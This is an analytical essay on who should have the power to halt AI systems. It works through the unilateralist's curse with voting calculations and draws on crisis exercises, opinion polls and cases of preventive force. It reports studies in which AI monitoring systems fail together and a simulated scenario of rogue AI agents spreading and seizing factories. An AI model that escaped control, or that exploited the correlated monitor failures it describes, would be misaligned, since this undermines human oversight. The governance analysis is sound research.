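The parties in the model aren't selfish, and their estimates are as likely to be too low as too high. The bias arises because a party that underestimates the act's value does nothing, which leaves the others free to go ahead. If the act is good, this helps the group, since somebody will almost certainly do it. Being able to undo a mistake reduces the harm but doesn't remove it, because people still spend resources reversing each other's acts, and damage may occur before anyone notices.

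The act could be shutting down an AI system that somebody believes is a threat, as in the case of the laboratory director who received a rival's test logs. If four other laboratories had the same logs and the same access to the data centre, and all four had held back, he should worry that his estimate was the most mistaken of the five. If he alone had both the logs and the access, n would be 1 and the curse would not arise, but nobody else would have checked his reading of the logs.

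### Five judges

We can also use Bostrom and colleagues' assumptions to compare thresholds other than a single vote. Suppose five judges vote on whether to stop an AI system. Stopping it has a true value of −1 if it is harmless and +1 if it is a threat. Each judge's estimate is the true value plus an independent normal error with a standard deviation of 1, and each votes to stop the system if their estimate is positive. Each judge is then wrong 15.9 per cent of the time, whether the system is harmless or a threat.

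A false alarm occurs when enough judges make the same mistake about a harmless system. If the group requires three votes, the chance that three, four or five judges do so is:

10 × 0.159³ × 0.841² + 5 × 0.159⁴ × 0.841 + 0.159⁵ = 0.031

The best threshold also depends on how common threats are and how much each error costs. Suppose 10 per cent of the systems that come before the judges are threats, and count the cost of one false alarm as 1. If a missed threat costs C, the expected cost per case is:

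0.9 × (false-alarm rate) + 0.1 × C × (missed-threat rate)

With three votes required and C equal to 10, this is 0.9 × 0.031 + 0.1 × 10 × 0.031, or about 0.06. The same calculation gives the other entries.

| Votes required | False alarms (harmless systems stopped) | Real threats acted on | Expected cost if a missed threat costs 10 | Expected cost if a missed threat costs 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
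| 1 | 57.8% | 99.99% | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| 2 | 18.1% | 99.7% | 0.17 | 0.44 |
| 3 | 3.1% | 96.9% | 0.06 | 3.13 |
| 4 | 0.3% | 81.9% | 0.18 | 18.10 |
| 5 | 0.01% | 42.2% | 0.58 | 57.84 |

Requiring three votes is best if a missed threat is 10 times as bad as a false alarm, and requiring two is best if it is 1,000 times as bad. Unanimity is the worst rule in both cases because it misses more than half of the real threats.

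Even if a missed threat is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, letting any single judge act is not justified, because four dissenting votes are strong evidence against a threat. If only one of the five judges sees a threat, the chance that there is one falls from 10 per cent to less than 0.1 per cent. Acting on that one vote is worthwhile only if a missed threat is more than about 1,340 times as bad as a false alarm.

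How much worse a missed threat is than a false alarm depends on the response as well as on the threat. A missed threat is much worse than a brief, unnecessary pause in testing, so it makes sense to require few votes for a pause. If a mistaken military strike would do as much harm as a missed threat, requiring four votes is best.

These figures are not forecasts, because nobody knows how often people misjudge AI threats or what proportion of suspected systems are dangerous. If only 1 per cent were threats, the best threshold at a ratio of 10 would rise from three votes to four. Two people who agree about how bad each kind of error is and trust the same judges could want different rules because they disagree about how likely a suspected system is to be dangerous.

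### Adding a cost of delay

The table assumes that collecting votes takes no time. Suppose instead that each vote after the first gives a real threat time to do 1 per cent of its full damage before anyone stops it. For a threshold of k, this adds:

0.1 × C × (share of threats acted on) × 0.01 × (k − 1)

When C is 10, requiring three votes is still best, with an expected loss of 0.08 compared with 0.18 for two votes. When C is 1,000, letting any judge act alone becomes the best rule. Its expected loss stays at 0.53, while the expected loss from requiring two votes rises to 1.44. At this ratio, letting any judge act alone would be best even with a much shorter delay, as long as each extra vote allowed at least about 0.09 per cent of the damage to occur.

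This is a strong argument for fast action by a few, but only if the threat is catastrophic and quick, and a false alarm does about a thousandth as much harm as a missed threat. The group would also stop 57.8 per cent of the harmless systems it considered, which people would tolerate only if the stops were brief and easy to reverse. One compromise is to let any judge order a short pause and require three votes to extend it. One person could then act quickly in the first hour without having the power to shut a system down for months.

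### The single vetoer

A unanimity rule, like unilateral action, lets one party determine the outcome. Bostrom and colleagues extend the curse to cases in which any member of a group can spoil an initiative. If the initiative is good and each member wrongly rejects it with probability p, the chance that somebody blocks it is again 1 − (1 − p)^n. In the table, five judges who must all agree fail to act on 57.8 per cent of real threats, the same rate at which they raise false alarms when any one of them can act.

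Their main example is the United Nations Security Council, where each of the five permanent members can veto a substantive resolution. The Soviet Union often blocked countries from joining the UN in the Council's early years, and Russia and China later blocked resolutions on the conflict in Syria. Bostrom and colleagues accept that some vetoes presumably reflect national interests, but their model covers only vetoes by members who sincerely misjudge the common good. Davis (2020), in *The heckler's veto is also subject to the unilateralist's curse*, applies the same argument to a single person who can veto an initiative on a group's behalf.

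One party acting alone can release a dangerous model or stop a safe one, so people who want to stop AI development and people who want to continue it can both appeal to the curse. If ten developers could each release a model with a true value of −1, the chance that at least one would do so is 82 per cent, even if all ten assessed it honestly. If five agencies could each halt a harmless model, the chance that at least one would do so is 57.8 per cent. Anyone who cites the curse against hasty shutdowns should also accept it as an argument against hasty releases.

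The unilateralist's curse is generally more serious for open releases than for temporary stops, because an open release by one company makes the model available to everyone for good. A pause binds only the company that adopts it, and an agency can usually lift an order to stop.

### Three remedies

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which people acting for the common good in these situations should reduce their likelihood of acting or blocking alone by enough to be expected to remove the group's bias. They describe three ways to do this.

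The parties could deliberate, sharing their data and reasoning before anyone acts. This can work better than voting, because a vote doesn't record how strong each person's evidence is. If the five judges averaged their estimates and acted when the average was positive, the standard deviation of the error would fall from 1 to 0.45. They would stop 1.3 per cent of harmless systems and 98.7 per cent of dangerous ones, which is better than a majority vote on both counts.

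But deliberation takes time, and the parties may not know who else is considering the same act. If the evidence is itself dangerous, they may also disagree about whether to share it. Well-informed people often disagree even after seeing all the evidence.

The parties could instead correct their own estimates. A sensible bidder in an auction bids less than her estimate, because she will win only if everyone else thought the item was worth less. Similarly, someone considering a unilateral act can ask what it would be worth if her estimate were the highest in the group. In one example from Bostrom and colleagues, the true value and the errors all come from a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. A lone party should then act on any positive estimate. With two parties, each should act only if its estimate exceeds 0.54, and with four, only if it exceeds 1.

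With four parties and a true value of −1, raising the bar from zero to 1 cuts the chance of a false alarm from 50 per cent to 9 per cent. It also cuts the share of threats with a value of +1 that they act on from 99.9 per cent to 94 per cent. The parties can raise the bar without communicating, but they have to guess how many others are in the same position and reason in a way that most people find unnatural. *Cursed Rationalizability* (2026) models a player who knows that others' choices depend on their information but ignores what that information implies for her own payoff. An official who reasoned like this would not think a model any safer after learning that four other agencies had examined it and left it running.

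*Rational Unilateralists Aren’t So Cursed*, an online essay, considers what fully rational parties would do. A party's choice matters only if nobody else acts. If the others follow their own impressions, their inaction means those impressions are all unfavourable, so the party should hold back too. But if everyone reasons this way and always holds back, the party learns nothing from the others' inaction and should follow its own impression.

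Parties acting alone can make harmful acts less likely by acting on favourable impressions only some of the time. Take fifteen parties whose impressions are right 75 per cent of the time, with good and harmful acts equally likely and both errors equally bad. The essay's equations imply that each party should act on a favourable impression about 15 per cent of the time. When an act is harmful, the chance that somebody takes it is then 43 per cent, compared with 99 per cent if they all simply follow their impressions. Adding more parties does not make a harmful act almost certain, so the curse is less severe for rational people than the basic model implies. Voting would still work much better, since a majority of the fifteen would approve a harmful act less than 2 per cent of the time. Real people may not be this rational, and juries in laboratory experiments only partly match the theory.

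The third remedy is deference, in which people keep their own opinions but let the group, or one member of it, decide what to do. Bostrom and colleagues call this "comply in action, defy in thought". Even an arbitrary rule for choosing who decides helps. If only the tallest of the five judges may act, the false-alarm rate falls from 57.8 to 15.9 per cent, because height is unrelated to overconfidence about a threat.

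They suggest several better rules. People could follow existing laws and institutions where these prevent unilateral action, or hold a majority vote and accept the result. If they cannot communicate, each could refrain from acting unless she thinks a majority would approve. In 1974 American microbiologists agreed to suspend research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources, until they had discussed its safety together. They kept to the agreement until the Asilomar conference of February 1975 produced guidelines for resuming the work.

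Deferring to national law fails when an act has effects abroad, because the country that views the act most favourably is the most likely to allow it. Voting also requires deciding who gets a vote. Bostrom and colleagues mainly consider a vote among those able to take the act, but they recognise that this can skew the result, since some people lack the ability only because they thought it unwise to develop it. A vote among companies that build frontier models would exclude both the researchers who had refused to build them and the millions of people affected. A party that intends to ignore the result if it loses has a weak claim to take part.

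### Would conformity have made history better?

Bostrom and colleagues admit that it is not at all clear whether universal conformity would have improved history. Dissidents have often acted against the wishes of most people around them and produced what is now widely regarded as progress. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, secret documents that revealed how hopeless the US military position in Vietnam was. Most people with access to them would presumably have voted against the leak.

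In an earlier working paper, *The Unilateralist's Curse* (2013), the same three philosophers conceded that their principle seemed to imply that Galileo should have obeyed the Church, which they called "embarrassing". They offered several replies. People may remember successful rebels better than the ones who did harm. A wider electorate might have supported the rebels, as much of the American public might have supported Ellsberg. Unilateral action may also have been useful because people used to be too deferential, and the curse partly corrected that bias.

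The working paper also considers whether the rebels were merely lucky. If they were, people have no reason to keep taking such risks and should adopt the principle. But if the rebels offset an excess of deference that still exists, removing the curse alone would make things worse. Bostrom and colleagues suspect that this excess has weakened in science, where people now win prizes for originality, but they do not measure it.

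Hornbein (2020) argues in *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* that the pressure to conform is still strong, because people defer to their peers, stay loyal to their friends and fear losing money or promotion if they dissent. He lists unilateralists who did a lot of good, including Harriet Tubman, who led people out of slavery, and Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer who in 1983 judged a warning of American missiles to be a false alarm. He thinks a general rule in favour of conformity would slow progress in most areas.

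Hornbein is right that a probability model cannot show that people currently act alone too often. But he lists only successes, so his list does not show the opposite either. Petrov's case also does little to support letting one person launch a strike against a dangerous AI, because his independent judgement helped to prevent the use of force. Hornbein accepts that sharing weapons technology calls for special caution, but he thinks people in that field already understand the harms and that well-meaning unilateralists play at most a minor part. This is harder to claim about AI, where experts disagree about which systems are dangerous.

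One reader replied to Hornbein that people should "think unilaterally, act multilaterally", meaning they should form opinions independently but combine them before doing anything important. Another pointed out that many of Ellsberg's colleagues were involved in what the papers revealed, so they weren't impartial judges of the common good. The same doubt would apply to a vote among AI company employees whose shares gain value when a model is released. The formal model assumes that everyone involved wants the common good, and a vote among people who don't may be no better than one honest person's decision.

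In *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, Stuart Armstrong (2016) accepts the mathematics but questions how often the problem arises in practice. He observes that societies have built institutions that limit the damage from individual errors. A researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should usually pass it on, because later testing exists to catch dangerous drugs. Markets even benefit from overly optimistic entrepreneurs, since most of their failures are small.

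He thinks the curse matters most for rare disasters, under-regulated areas and new technologies, and he put future AI in all three categories. His reply therefore limits where the curse matters, but still leaves AI among those cases. It also suggests judging powers to stop AI by whether someone could correct a mistake later. An agency's mistaken order would do limited harm if a court could lift it the next morning, much as later trials limit the harm from a mistaken choice of molecule. With secret sabotage, nobody would have a later chance to catch the error.

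### Condorcet's theorem and shared mistakes

The case for voting rests largely on a result the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. Suppose voters choose between two options, one of which is correct. Each voter is right with the same probability, above one half, and judges independently. The probability that the majority is right then rises with the size of the group and approaches certainty. In the table, a single judge is right 84.1 per cent of the time, a majority of three 93.2 per cent, a majority of five 96.9 per cent and a majority of nine 99.3 per cent.

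The effect reverses if voters are wrong more often than right. When each has a 40 per cent chance of being right, a majority of three is right 35 per cent of the time and a majority of five 32 per cent. Adding people also may not help if the newcomers know less than the existing members. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems*, the larger group then does better only if the benefit of outvoting individual errors exceeds the loss of average competence.

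Condorcet's theorem and the unilateralist's curse are closely related. As a group grows, its average estimate tends to move closer to the truth, while its highest estimate tends to move further above the truth. A majority vote roughly follows the group's middle estimate, while a rule that lets any member act alone follows the highest.

Both results assume that errors are independent, which is often false even when people vote in secret without talking to each other. Five judges who read the same forged log can all make the same mistake. Dietrich and List, in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, argue that this situation is common in courtrooms and expert panels. The encyclopedia describes a version of the theorem that allows for misleading evidence. Larger groups still do better in it, but their accuracy approaches a limit below certainty, because even a thousand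 experts who interpret the log very well can be wrong if the log is false.

Suppose that the five judges in the example share one estimate in half of all cases, and so make the same error, while in the other half their errors are independent. If any judge can act alone, false alarms fall from 57.8 per cent with fully independent errors to 36.9 per cent, because there are fewer separate chances for error. If three votes are required, false alarms rise from 3.1 to 9.5 per cent, and if all five are required, they rise from 0.01 to 7.9 per cent. Shared errors therefore weaken both the curse and the protection that a higher threshold provides.

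They also increase the number of missed threats. When a missed threat is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, requiring two votes is still the best rule, but its expected loss rises from 0.44 to 8.2. Letting any judge act alone gives an expected loss of 8.3, so the choice between one vote and two hardly matters. The group would gain far more by getting a second, independent source of evidence.

Deliberation makes judgements more alike, since everyone hears the same arguments, but it usually also makes each person better informed. According to the encyclopedia, deliberation generally improves judgement, except when a group spreads misleading evidence or follows a bad leader. The benefit is larger when members bring different sources to the discussion, so a panel of an engineer who had tested the model, an intelligence analyst and an independent evaluator would probably gain more from talking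 than three engineers from the same team.

Companies that use AI systems to monitor other AI systems face the same difficulty. *Reading Right, Acting Wrong* (2026) examined cases in which 14 AI systems understood the facts of a situation but chose the wrong action. Of these errors, 56 per cent occurred in situations where at least seven systems failed in the same way, compared with the 16 per cent expected by chance. In 141 situations, all 14 failed. *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026) found that copies of one model tend to fail together. If five copies always made the same mistakes, their false-alarm rate would be 15.9 per cent whether the company required one vote or five.

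## Experiments and surveys: how groups act under threat and whom the public trusts

The unilateralist's curse arises among people who share a goal but misjudge how to reach it. Governments and companies often have different goals, and they may have to decide quickly. Laboratory games, simulated crises and opinion polls offer some evidence of how people behave in such conditions, though none of it comes from a real decision to stop an AI.

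### A game in which anyone can act for everyone

Solar geoengineering would cool the planet by reducing the sunlight that reaches it. One country could afford to do it alone, and this would affect every other country's weather. Economists call it "free-driving" when the country that wants the most cooling imposes its choice on the rest.

Abatayo, Bosetti and colleagues (2020), in *Solar geoengineering may lead to excessive cooling and high strategic uncertainty*, tested this idea on 144 undergraduates at the University of Bologna. They never mentioned the climate. The students played in pairs, and the two members of a pair had to agree on how many units to produce. In the main part of the experiment, six pairs formed a group and played 15 rounds. The group's total production affected all six, but two pairs did best with a total of 2, two with a total of 6 and two with a total of 10. Each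 pair's earnings in a round, in points, were:

150 − 4 × (units the pair produced) − 10 × (distance between the group's total and the pair's preferred total)

While the total is below 10, a pair that prefers 10 spends 4 points on another unit and gains 10, whatever happens to the others. Theory therefore predicts a total of 10, although the group as a whole earns most at 6. The actual average was 9.8. The pairs that preferred 10 produced 86 per cent of the units, and combined earnings were 82 per cent of the possible maximum.

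Everyone knew everyone else's preferences and exactly what each unit would do, so pooling evidence would not have helped. Requiring both members of a pair to agree did not help the other pairs either. Similarly, several countries could agree about how dangerous an AI system was but depend on it to different degrees, and the country with the least to lose could shut it down for all of them.

In half of the sessions, pairs could also produce negative units, which cancelled other pairs' production. This lowered the average total to 5.97, almost exactly the group's best level of 6, but the total was 6 in only 4.4 per cent of rounds. It was zero or lower in about 23 per cent of rounds and at least 15 in about 16 per cent. Combined earnings fell to 34 per cent of the maximum, and every type of pair did worse.

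| Total the pair preferred | Average earnings without counteraction | Average earnings with counteraction |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 70 | 33 |
| 6 | 109 | 67 |
| 10 | 115 | 23 |

A third of the loss came from pairs spending points to cancel each other out. The rest came from totals that swung too high or too low. Abatayo and colleagues suggest that many pairs avoided extreme moves for fear of starting an escalation, which made it harder for the others to predict the total. The swings shrank with practice but never disappeared.

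This is a reason not to rely on rivals to correct each other's unilateral acts, for example by restarting systems that another state has shut down. It is little evidence about a court that can lift an order under rules everyone knows, because the game had no such body. No rule in the 2020 results both reduced over-use and left the group better off. Abatayo and colleagues also ran versions with treaties and with payments between pairs, but kept those results for a separate paper. They expected communication would probably help, but in these sessions students could talk only to their own partner.

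The game does not reliably predict what governments will do. A pair that preferred a total of 2 lost only 40 points more, worth 20 euro cents, when the total was 10 than when it was 6. Each version had only six groups of six pairs. The students had no voters, allies or armies. The researchers note that the threat of military retaliation might restrain free-driving between real countries, while inequality between countries might make it worse. The effects of each choice were also certain and ended with the round, whereas a mistaken shutdown or release of an AI could do permanent damage.

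In the European Institute on Economics and the Environment's *The human factor limits hope of climate fixes*, one of the researchers defends the method by comparing it to testing a prototype aircraft in a wind tunnel. The comparison is fair for finding flaws. If an arrangement fails among students who have full information and little to lose, its designers should want to know why. But nobody knows how to scale up from pairs of students to cabinets the way engineers scale up from a model wing to a real one.

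### Officials in simulated AI crises

Tabletop exercises put more suitable people in a more realistic situation but lose most of the experimental control. RAND has run the largest series. Girven, who works on it, counts 52 runs of nine scenarios in about a year, totaling more than 1,400 hours of play.

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs, beginning in spring 2025, of a scenario called "Robot Insurgency". The 50 participants, 17 current or former US government officials and 33 analysts, played the senior officials who advise the President on national security. At the start they learned that a cyberattack on vehicles, drones and infrastructure had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and that nobody knew who was behind it. In the second half, set a week later, they learned that the attackers were uncontrolled AI agents that had spread around the world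 and were taking over factories. The exercise took two hours and required no preparation.

The players' advice depended mostly on whom they blamed. If China had launched the attack, they considered it an act of war and wanted to pre-empt further Chinese moves, for instance around Taiwan. If a rogue AI had launched it, they wanted China's immediate help to lock down networks. They saw that they could not do both, so wrongly blaming China and acting quickly might have antagonised the country whose help they needed most. They also looked for measures that made sense whoever was responsible, such as isolating data centres that the attackers might have compromised.

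The players had no fast way to trace the attack or analyse the AI. In all four runs they wanted to shut down infected machines but doubted that the government could do it. They did not know which systems were most at risk or what side effects switching them off would have. Much of the knowledge and equipment they needed belonged to private companies, some of them abroad. A President who accepted their advice would have had the authority to decide but might not have been able to carry out the decision.

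*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports on sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with 15 to 20 senior officials playing members of a cabinet. In the scenario, criminals were using a fictional model, FlowGPT, for large-scale cyberattacks. The government had publicly backed and funded the model's developer, so it could not act against the company without admitting its own failure. The officials had no independent way to assess the model and had to rely on what the developer chose to tell them.

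They had no agreed threshold for a national crisis, so they spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding. International negotiations were too slow to help. Then a competitor released an equally capable model with few safeguards, in a form that anyone could download. Any leverage the government had over FlowGPT's developer did not help it control the competitor's model.

These difficulties support Elaine Scarry's argument for deliberating before an emergency. The players in both sets of exercises wanted plans, and the Europeans also wanted thresholds agreed beforehand. But every group was a committee, so the exercises can't show whether a single official would have decided better or worse. Both scenarios also began with a real attack, and no version featured a harmless system that looked dangerous, so an official who always favoured drastic action would never have raised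 a false alarm.

An exercise by the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, came closer to that situation. In *Responding to the Unknown*, participants received ambiguous intelligence about a possible loss of control at a frontier AI laboratory, followed by signs of foreign interference. Organisers could measure false alarms by running such an exercise many times and secretly making the system harmless in some runs.

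RAND's reports also depend on note-takers and analysts, who judge which parts of a discussion mattered. The reports are good evidence of what experienced people find they lack in such a crisis, but weaker evidence of what a president would do, because the players knew that nobody would die if they were wrong.

### How much the public fears AI

The research firm Public First surveyed 2,064 US adults online about AI for the news outlet Politico from 13 to 15 September 2026. According to The Blaze's *Poll* (2026), 17 per cent believed that AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20 per cent saw a significant risk of it and 26 per cent a moderate risk, for a total of 63 per cent. Klaassen and Frazier's *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (2026) gives this total as six in ten, while The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) rounds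 it up to about two-thirds. Forty-eight per cent of respondents favoured pausing AI development, 31 per cent wanted it to continue and 22 per cent did not know.

Public First did its interviews just as warnings from current and former Anthropic employees were making headlines, which may have raised the figures. But concern about the speed of AI was widespread well before then. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports that 63 per cent of US adults held that view in February. In an AP-NORC poll reported in October, 64 per cent said AI was developing too fast. The two polls offered different answer options, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but they give no sign that the summer's incidents transformed public opinion.

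Many people who expect AI to cause a catastrophe don't treat it as urgent. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) describes a survey of 3,008 registered voters in which 27 per cent thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6 per cent named AI as one of their two most important issues. A politician who sought emergency powers because of the first figure might find little support for them at the next election.

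### Whom the public wants to decide

Public fear of AI does not translate into trust in the political leaders who could restrain it. In an AP-NORC poll reported in the Los Angeles Times article *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the US government to keep AI under human control. Yet 67 per cent disapproved of President Trump's handling of AI, and few thought either main party had an advantage on the issue. CBS News similarly found that most Americans doubt government policy will ensure that people use AI appropriately.

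According to Gallup (2026), most Americans also have little or no trust in businesses to use AI responsibly, and that trust has declined. People can want the government to have a power and distrust the officials who hold it now without contradicting themselves, especially if they think the alternative is to leave the matter to companies.

When pollsters ask who should be in charge of AI, the answers depend heavily on the options. In February and March 2026, the Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania asked 1,330 adults whether the federal government or the states should take the lead on regulating AI. Fifty-two per cent chose the federal government, 15 per cent chose the states, and 33 per cent were not sure (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Fox News gave voters a longer list. The tech industry came first with 28 per cent, ahead of state governments with 26 and Congress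 with 24, and 11 per cent chose the president.

A majority chooses the federal government when the only alternative is the states, but Congress and the president together get 35 per cent when the industry is also an option. The industry's narrow lead in the Fox poll is hardly a mandate either, since only 28 per cent of voters chose it.

International bodies rank high in polls that include them as an option. Future of Life Institute's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) reports a survey of 2,000 US adults from September and October 2025. Respondents favoured international scientific organisations, national regulators and independent scientific organisations to decide whether and how to develop advanced AI. The companies developing it came fourth, but they came first among the 15 per cent of respondents who knew least about what AI can already do.

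The institute campaigns for stricter control of advanced AI. Before answering, respondents read descriptions of the technology that mentioned both its promised benefits and critics' warnings of extreme risks. Most people have neither in mind when they form an opinion. Nearly three-quarters supported slow, heavily regulated development, and just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause until developers prove the technology safe. At least a third must therefore have supported both, which suggests that many were expressing general caution more than choosing a policy.

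None of these polls covered who should be able to halt a running system in an emergency. Someone who wants Congress to write the rules might still want an agency to apply them in a crisis. Courts were not among the leading answers, although a court could review a shutdown no matter who ordered it.

### Why acceptance is not a right to decide

Suppose pollsters did ask about emergencies, and 80 per cent of Americans wanted the president to be able to shut down any AI system. The result would show that the public accepts such a power, but not that the president has a right to it. A majority may be content for an official to seize a company's data centre without a hearing because its members don't own one. On Estlund's view, reasonable objections from the people subject to the power can count against it even if few people raise them.

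Every poll described here also left out affected people in other countries, and some covered only registered voters. Respondents answer in a few seconds, without having to examine the evidence or answer for the result. An election also counts uninformed opinions, but it does so under a rule fixed beforehand, and the winner has to stand for re-election.

Acceptance still matters in practice because an order works better if people cooperate with it. In two of the RAND exercises on the robot insurgency, players tried to work out how the public would react. At first they worried about panic. Once they knew a rogue AI was responsible, they also wanted to know how ordinary people might act against it themselves. If people distrust whoever is in charge of the response, more of them may decide to act alone.

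## History and international law: preventive force by one state or by many

States have sometimes attacked another country because they expected it to become dangerous. They acted on disputed evidence and used real weapons, so these attacks are in some ways a better guide than simulated crises. International law has also long addressed when a state may decide for itself that another is a threat.

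### The Caroline test

In December 1837, rebels against British rule in Canada held an island on the Canadian side of the Niagara River. Many were American citizens, and the US government had tried with little success to stop Americans from helping them. An American steamer, the Caroline, was bringing the rebels men and supplies. As Kearley recounts in *Raising the Caroline*, the local British commander planned to destroy the ship at the island, but by nightfall it had returned to the New York shore. He attacked it there anyway. The people on board did not resist, but the attackers killed two of them, burned the ship and sent it over Niagara Falls.

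Britain called this self-defence. In 1841 the US Secretary of State, Daniel Webster, replied that Britain would have to prove that its need to defend itself was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". It would also have to prove that the attackers had done nothing unreasonable or excessive, because the necessity that justified the attack also limited it.

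Kearley thinks the many lawyers who now apply this test to all self-defence are mistaken. Webster was writing about force inside a country at peace, and commentators extended his sentence to other cases only after 1945. If the test applied to all self-defence, it might even forbid a state to repel an invasion of an empty region, since the danger to the nation would not be overwhelming.

The dispute hardly matters for an attack on a foreign AI company, because even Webster's narrow rule would seem to apply. The Caroline was a private ship in a country whose government had failed to control its citizens, and a reckless company's data centre could be in the same position. A state that bombed the data centre because of what the company might build next year would not meet Webster's rule, since it would have plenty of time to deliberate.

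### The Charter and the veto

Britain had judged its own case, but the United Nations Charter of 1945 gave most such judgements to the Security Council. Article 2(4) forbids states to threaten or use force against each other's territory or political independence. Under Article 39, the Council determines whether there is a threat to the peace, and under Article 42 it may take military action if it considers milder measures, such as sanctions, inadequate. Article 51 leaves states the right to defend themselves, alone or together, "if an armed attack occurs", until the Council has taken the necessary measures. States must immediately report any action they take in self-defence to the Council.

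Under Article 27 of the UN Charter, the Security Council needs nine votes out of fifteen to act, and the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France can each veto a substantive decision. One of these five can therefore block action that every other member supports. The United States or China, for example, could veto any resolution authorizing force against a laboratory on its own soil. But the veto also stops the Council from acting when a decision might set the great powers against each other, and for this reason the political scientist I. L. Claude compared it to a fuse in an electrical circuit.

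Hardly anything restrains the permanent members of the UN Security Council when they agree. Buchanan and Keohane, in *Precommitment Regimes for Intervention*, note that no court can review the Council's decisions and that its most important negotiations are secret. They still judge it legitimate on balance, partly because research finds that peacekeeping works. They think its worst failures have been failures to act on threats, as in the Rwandan genocide of 1994. They conclude that the Council has a right to authorise intervention but not an exclusive one, so other states may try to build a better institution.

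### Striking first

Pre-emptive force responds to an attack that is about to happen, and preventive force to a danger that may arise later. Lawyers disagree about whether Article 51 of the UN Charter allows even pre-emptive force. *Taming the Doctrine of Pre-Emption*, a chapter in an Oxford handbook, describes a strict view that allows self-defence only after an armed attack has occurred. Its supporters prefer a clear rule to a vague one, and want the Security Council to judge threats that have not yet materialised. But most analysts accept force against an imminent attack, according to the think tank Brookings (2016). "Imminent" usually covers an army mobilised with apparently aggressive intent as well as missiles already in the air.

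In 2003 the UN Secretary-General, Kofi Annan, appointed a panel to consider more distant threats. As ASIL's *International Law and the Report of the High-Level U.N. Panel on Threats* records, the panel answered that a state with good arguments and evidence for preventive action should take them to the Security Council. Gareth Evans's *When is it right to fight?* explains one worry, that the state taking action would otherwise be the only judge of whether the threat was real. The Stanley Center adds that even a state acting pre-emptively has to prove that the attack it feared was real and imminent, and may face at least a political judgement if the attack was not.

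The law may restrain powerful states less than its text suggests. *If I Had a Rocket Launcher* argues that governments have gradually broadened the meaning of self-defence until it supports what the strongest states want to do.

Waiting until an attack is imminent can make it harder to stop. Buchanan and Keohane (2004), in *The Preventive Use of Force*, note that Britain and France had better reason to regard Germany as a threat in 1939 than in 1936, but that the threat had become harder to avert. This may be a bigger problem with AI. An army takes days or weeks to mobilise and others can watch it do so, whereas an AI system that is about to escape might give no visible sign.

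### Osirak, 1981

On 7 June 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a research reactor that France was building for Iraq near Baghdad. The raid killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French engineer. Israel's prime minister, Menachem Begin, said that Iraq intended to make plutonium there for bombs to use against Israel.

Begin's cabinet approved the raid after months of argument, so the decision was collective within the government, but Israel acted without other states. Outsiders could examine some of the evidence. Iraq had signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had visited the site and reported no violation. Israel doubted that inspectors would catch Iraq diverting material, and it pointed to Saddam Hussein's hostility, which nobody disputed.

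Israel had little time left to strike, although an Iraqi bomb was probably still years away. Begin argued that once Iraq's reactor was running, bombing it would spread radioactive material over Baghdad. Someone who fears that an AI model will soon be copied too widely to be recalled could make a similar argument. This is a reason to attack early if at all, but it does not make the threat any more certain.

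Nobody outside Israel could overrule the decision, because nobody outside knew of it. Twelve days later the Security Council unanimously condemned the raid as a clear violation of the Charter and said Iraq was entitled to redress. The United States voted in favour and held back some fighter aircraft from Israel for about two months. The Council imposed no sanctions, and Israel never compensated Iraq. Begin narrowly won an election at the end of June.

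People still dispute whether the raid worked. Its defenders say that it denied Saddam plutonium and that he had no bomb when he invaded Kuwait in 1990. Dick Cheney, the US defence secretary during the war that followed, thanked the raid's commander for making his job easier. But critics point out that the reactor was poorly suited to making plutonium and that inspectors and French technicians would have been watching it. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer argues that before the raid Iraq had only been drifting towards a weapons option, and that afterwards Saddam committed to a much larger secret programme based on enriching uranium. Foreign intelligence services largely missed this programme until inspectors uncovered it after the 1991 war.

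Both sides may be right, because the raid probably closed one route to a bomb and also made Iraq more determined to find another. No one can say which effect was larger without knowing what Saddam would have done with a working reactor.

### Kosovo, 1999

On 24 March 1999, NATO began a 78-day bombing campaign against Yugoslavia to stop Serbian forces from attacking the Albanian majority in the province of Kosovo. It is the best-known case of a group of states acting without the UN Security Council's approval, though it was not preventive force in the strict sense because the violence had begun the year before.

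NATO's nineteen members decided on the 1999 Kosovo bombing campaign by consensus, so any of them could have blocked it, but they had no mandate from outside the alliance. The UN Security Council had declared the situation in Kosovo a threat to peace in 1998 but had not authorised force, and Russia and China would have vetoed a resolution that did. Two days into the bombing, Russia proposed that the Council demand a halt, and lost by twelve votes to three. Support was not always firm within the alliance either, and in April the US House of Representatives split 213 to 213 on whether to back the air campaign.

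NATO's evidence was unusually public. International monitors in Kosovo had reported on a massacre there in January, and journalists could interview refugees. Time was short because people were already dying. But Serbian forces responded to the bombing by driving more than 800,000 people out of the province, most of whom returned after the war. NATO's bombs killed about 500 civilians, by Human Rights Watch's count.

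Accountability for the bombing was patchy. Yugoslavia sued NATO countries at the International Court of Justice, but the court found it had no jurisdiction and never ruled on whether the bombing was lawful. The prosecutor of the UN war crimes tribunal reviewed the campaign and declined to open an investigation. The United States compensated China for mistakenly bombing the Chinese embassy in Belgrade.

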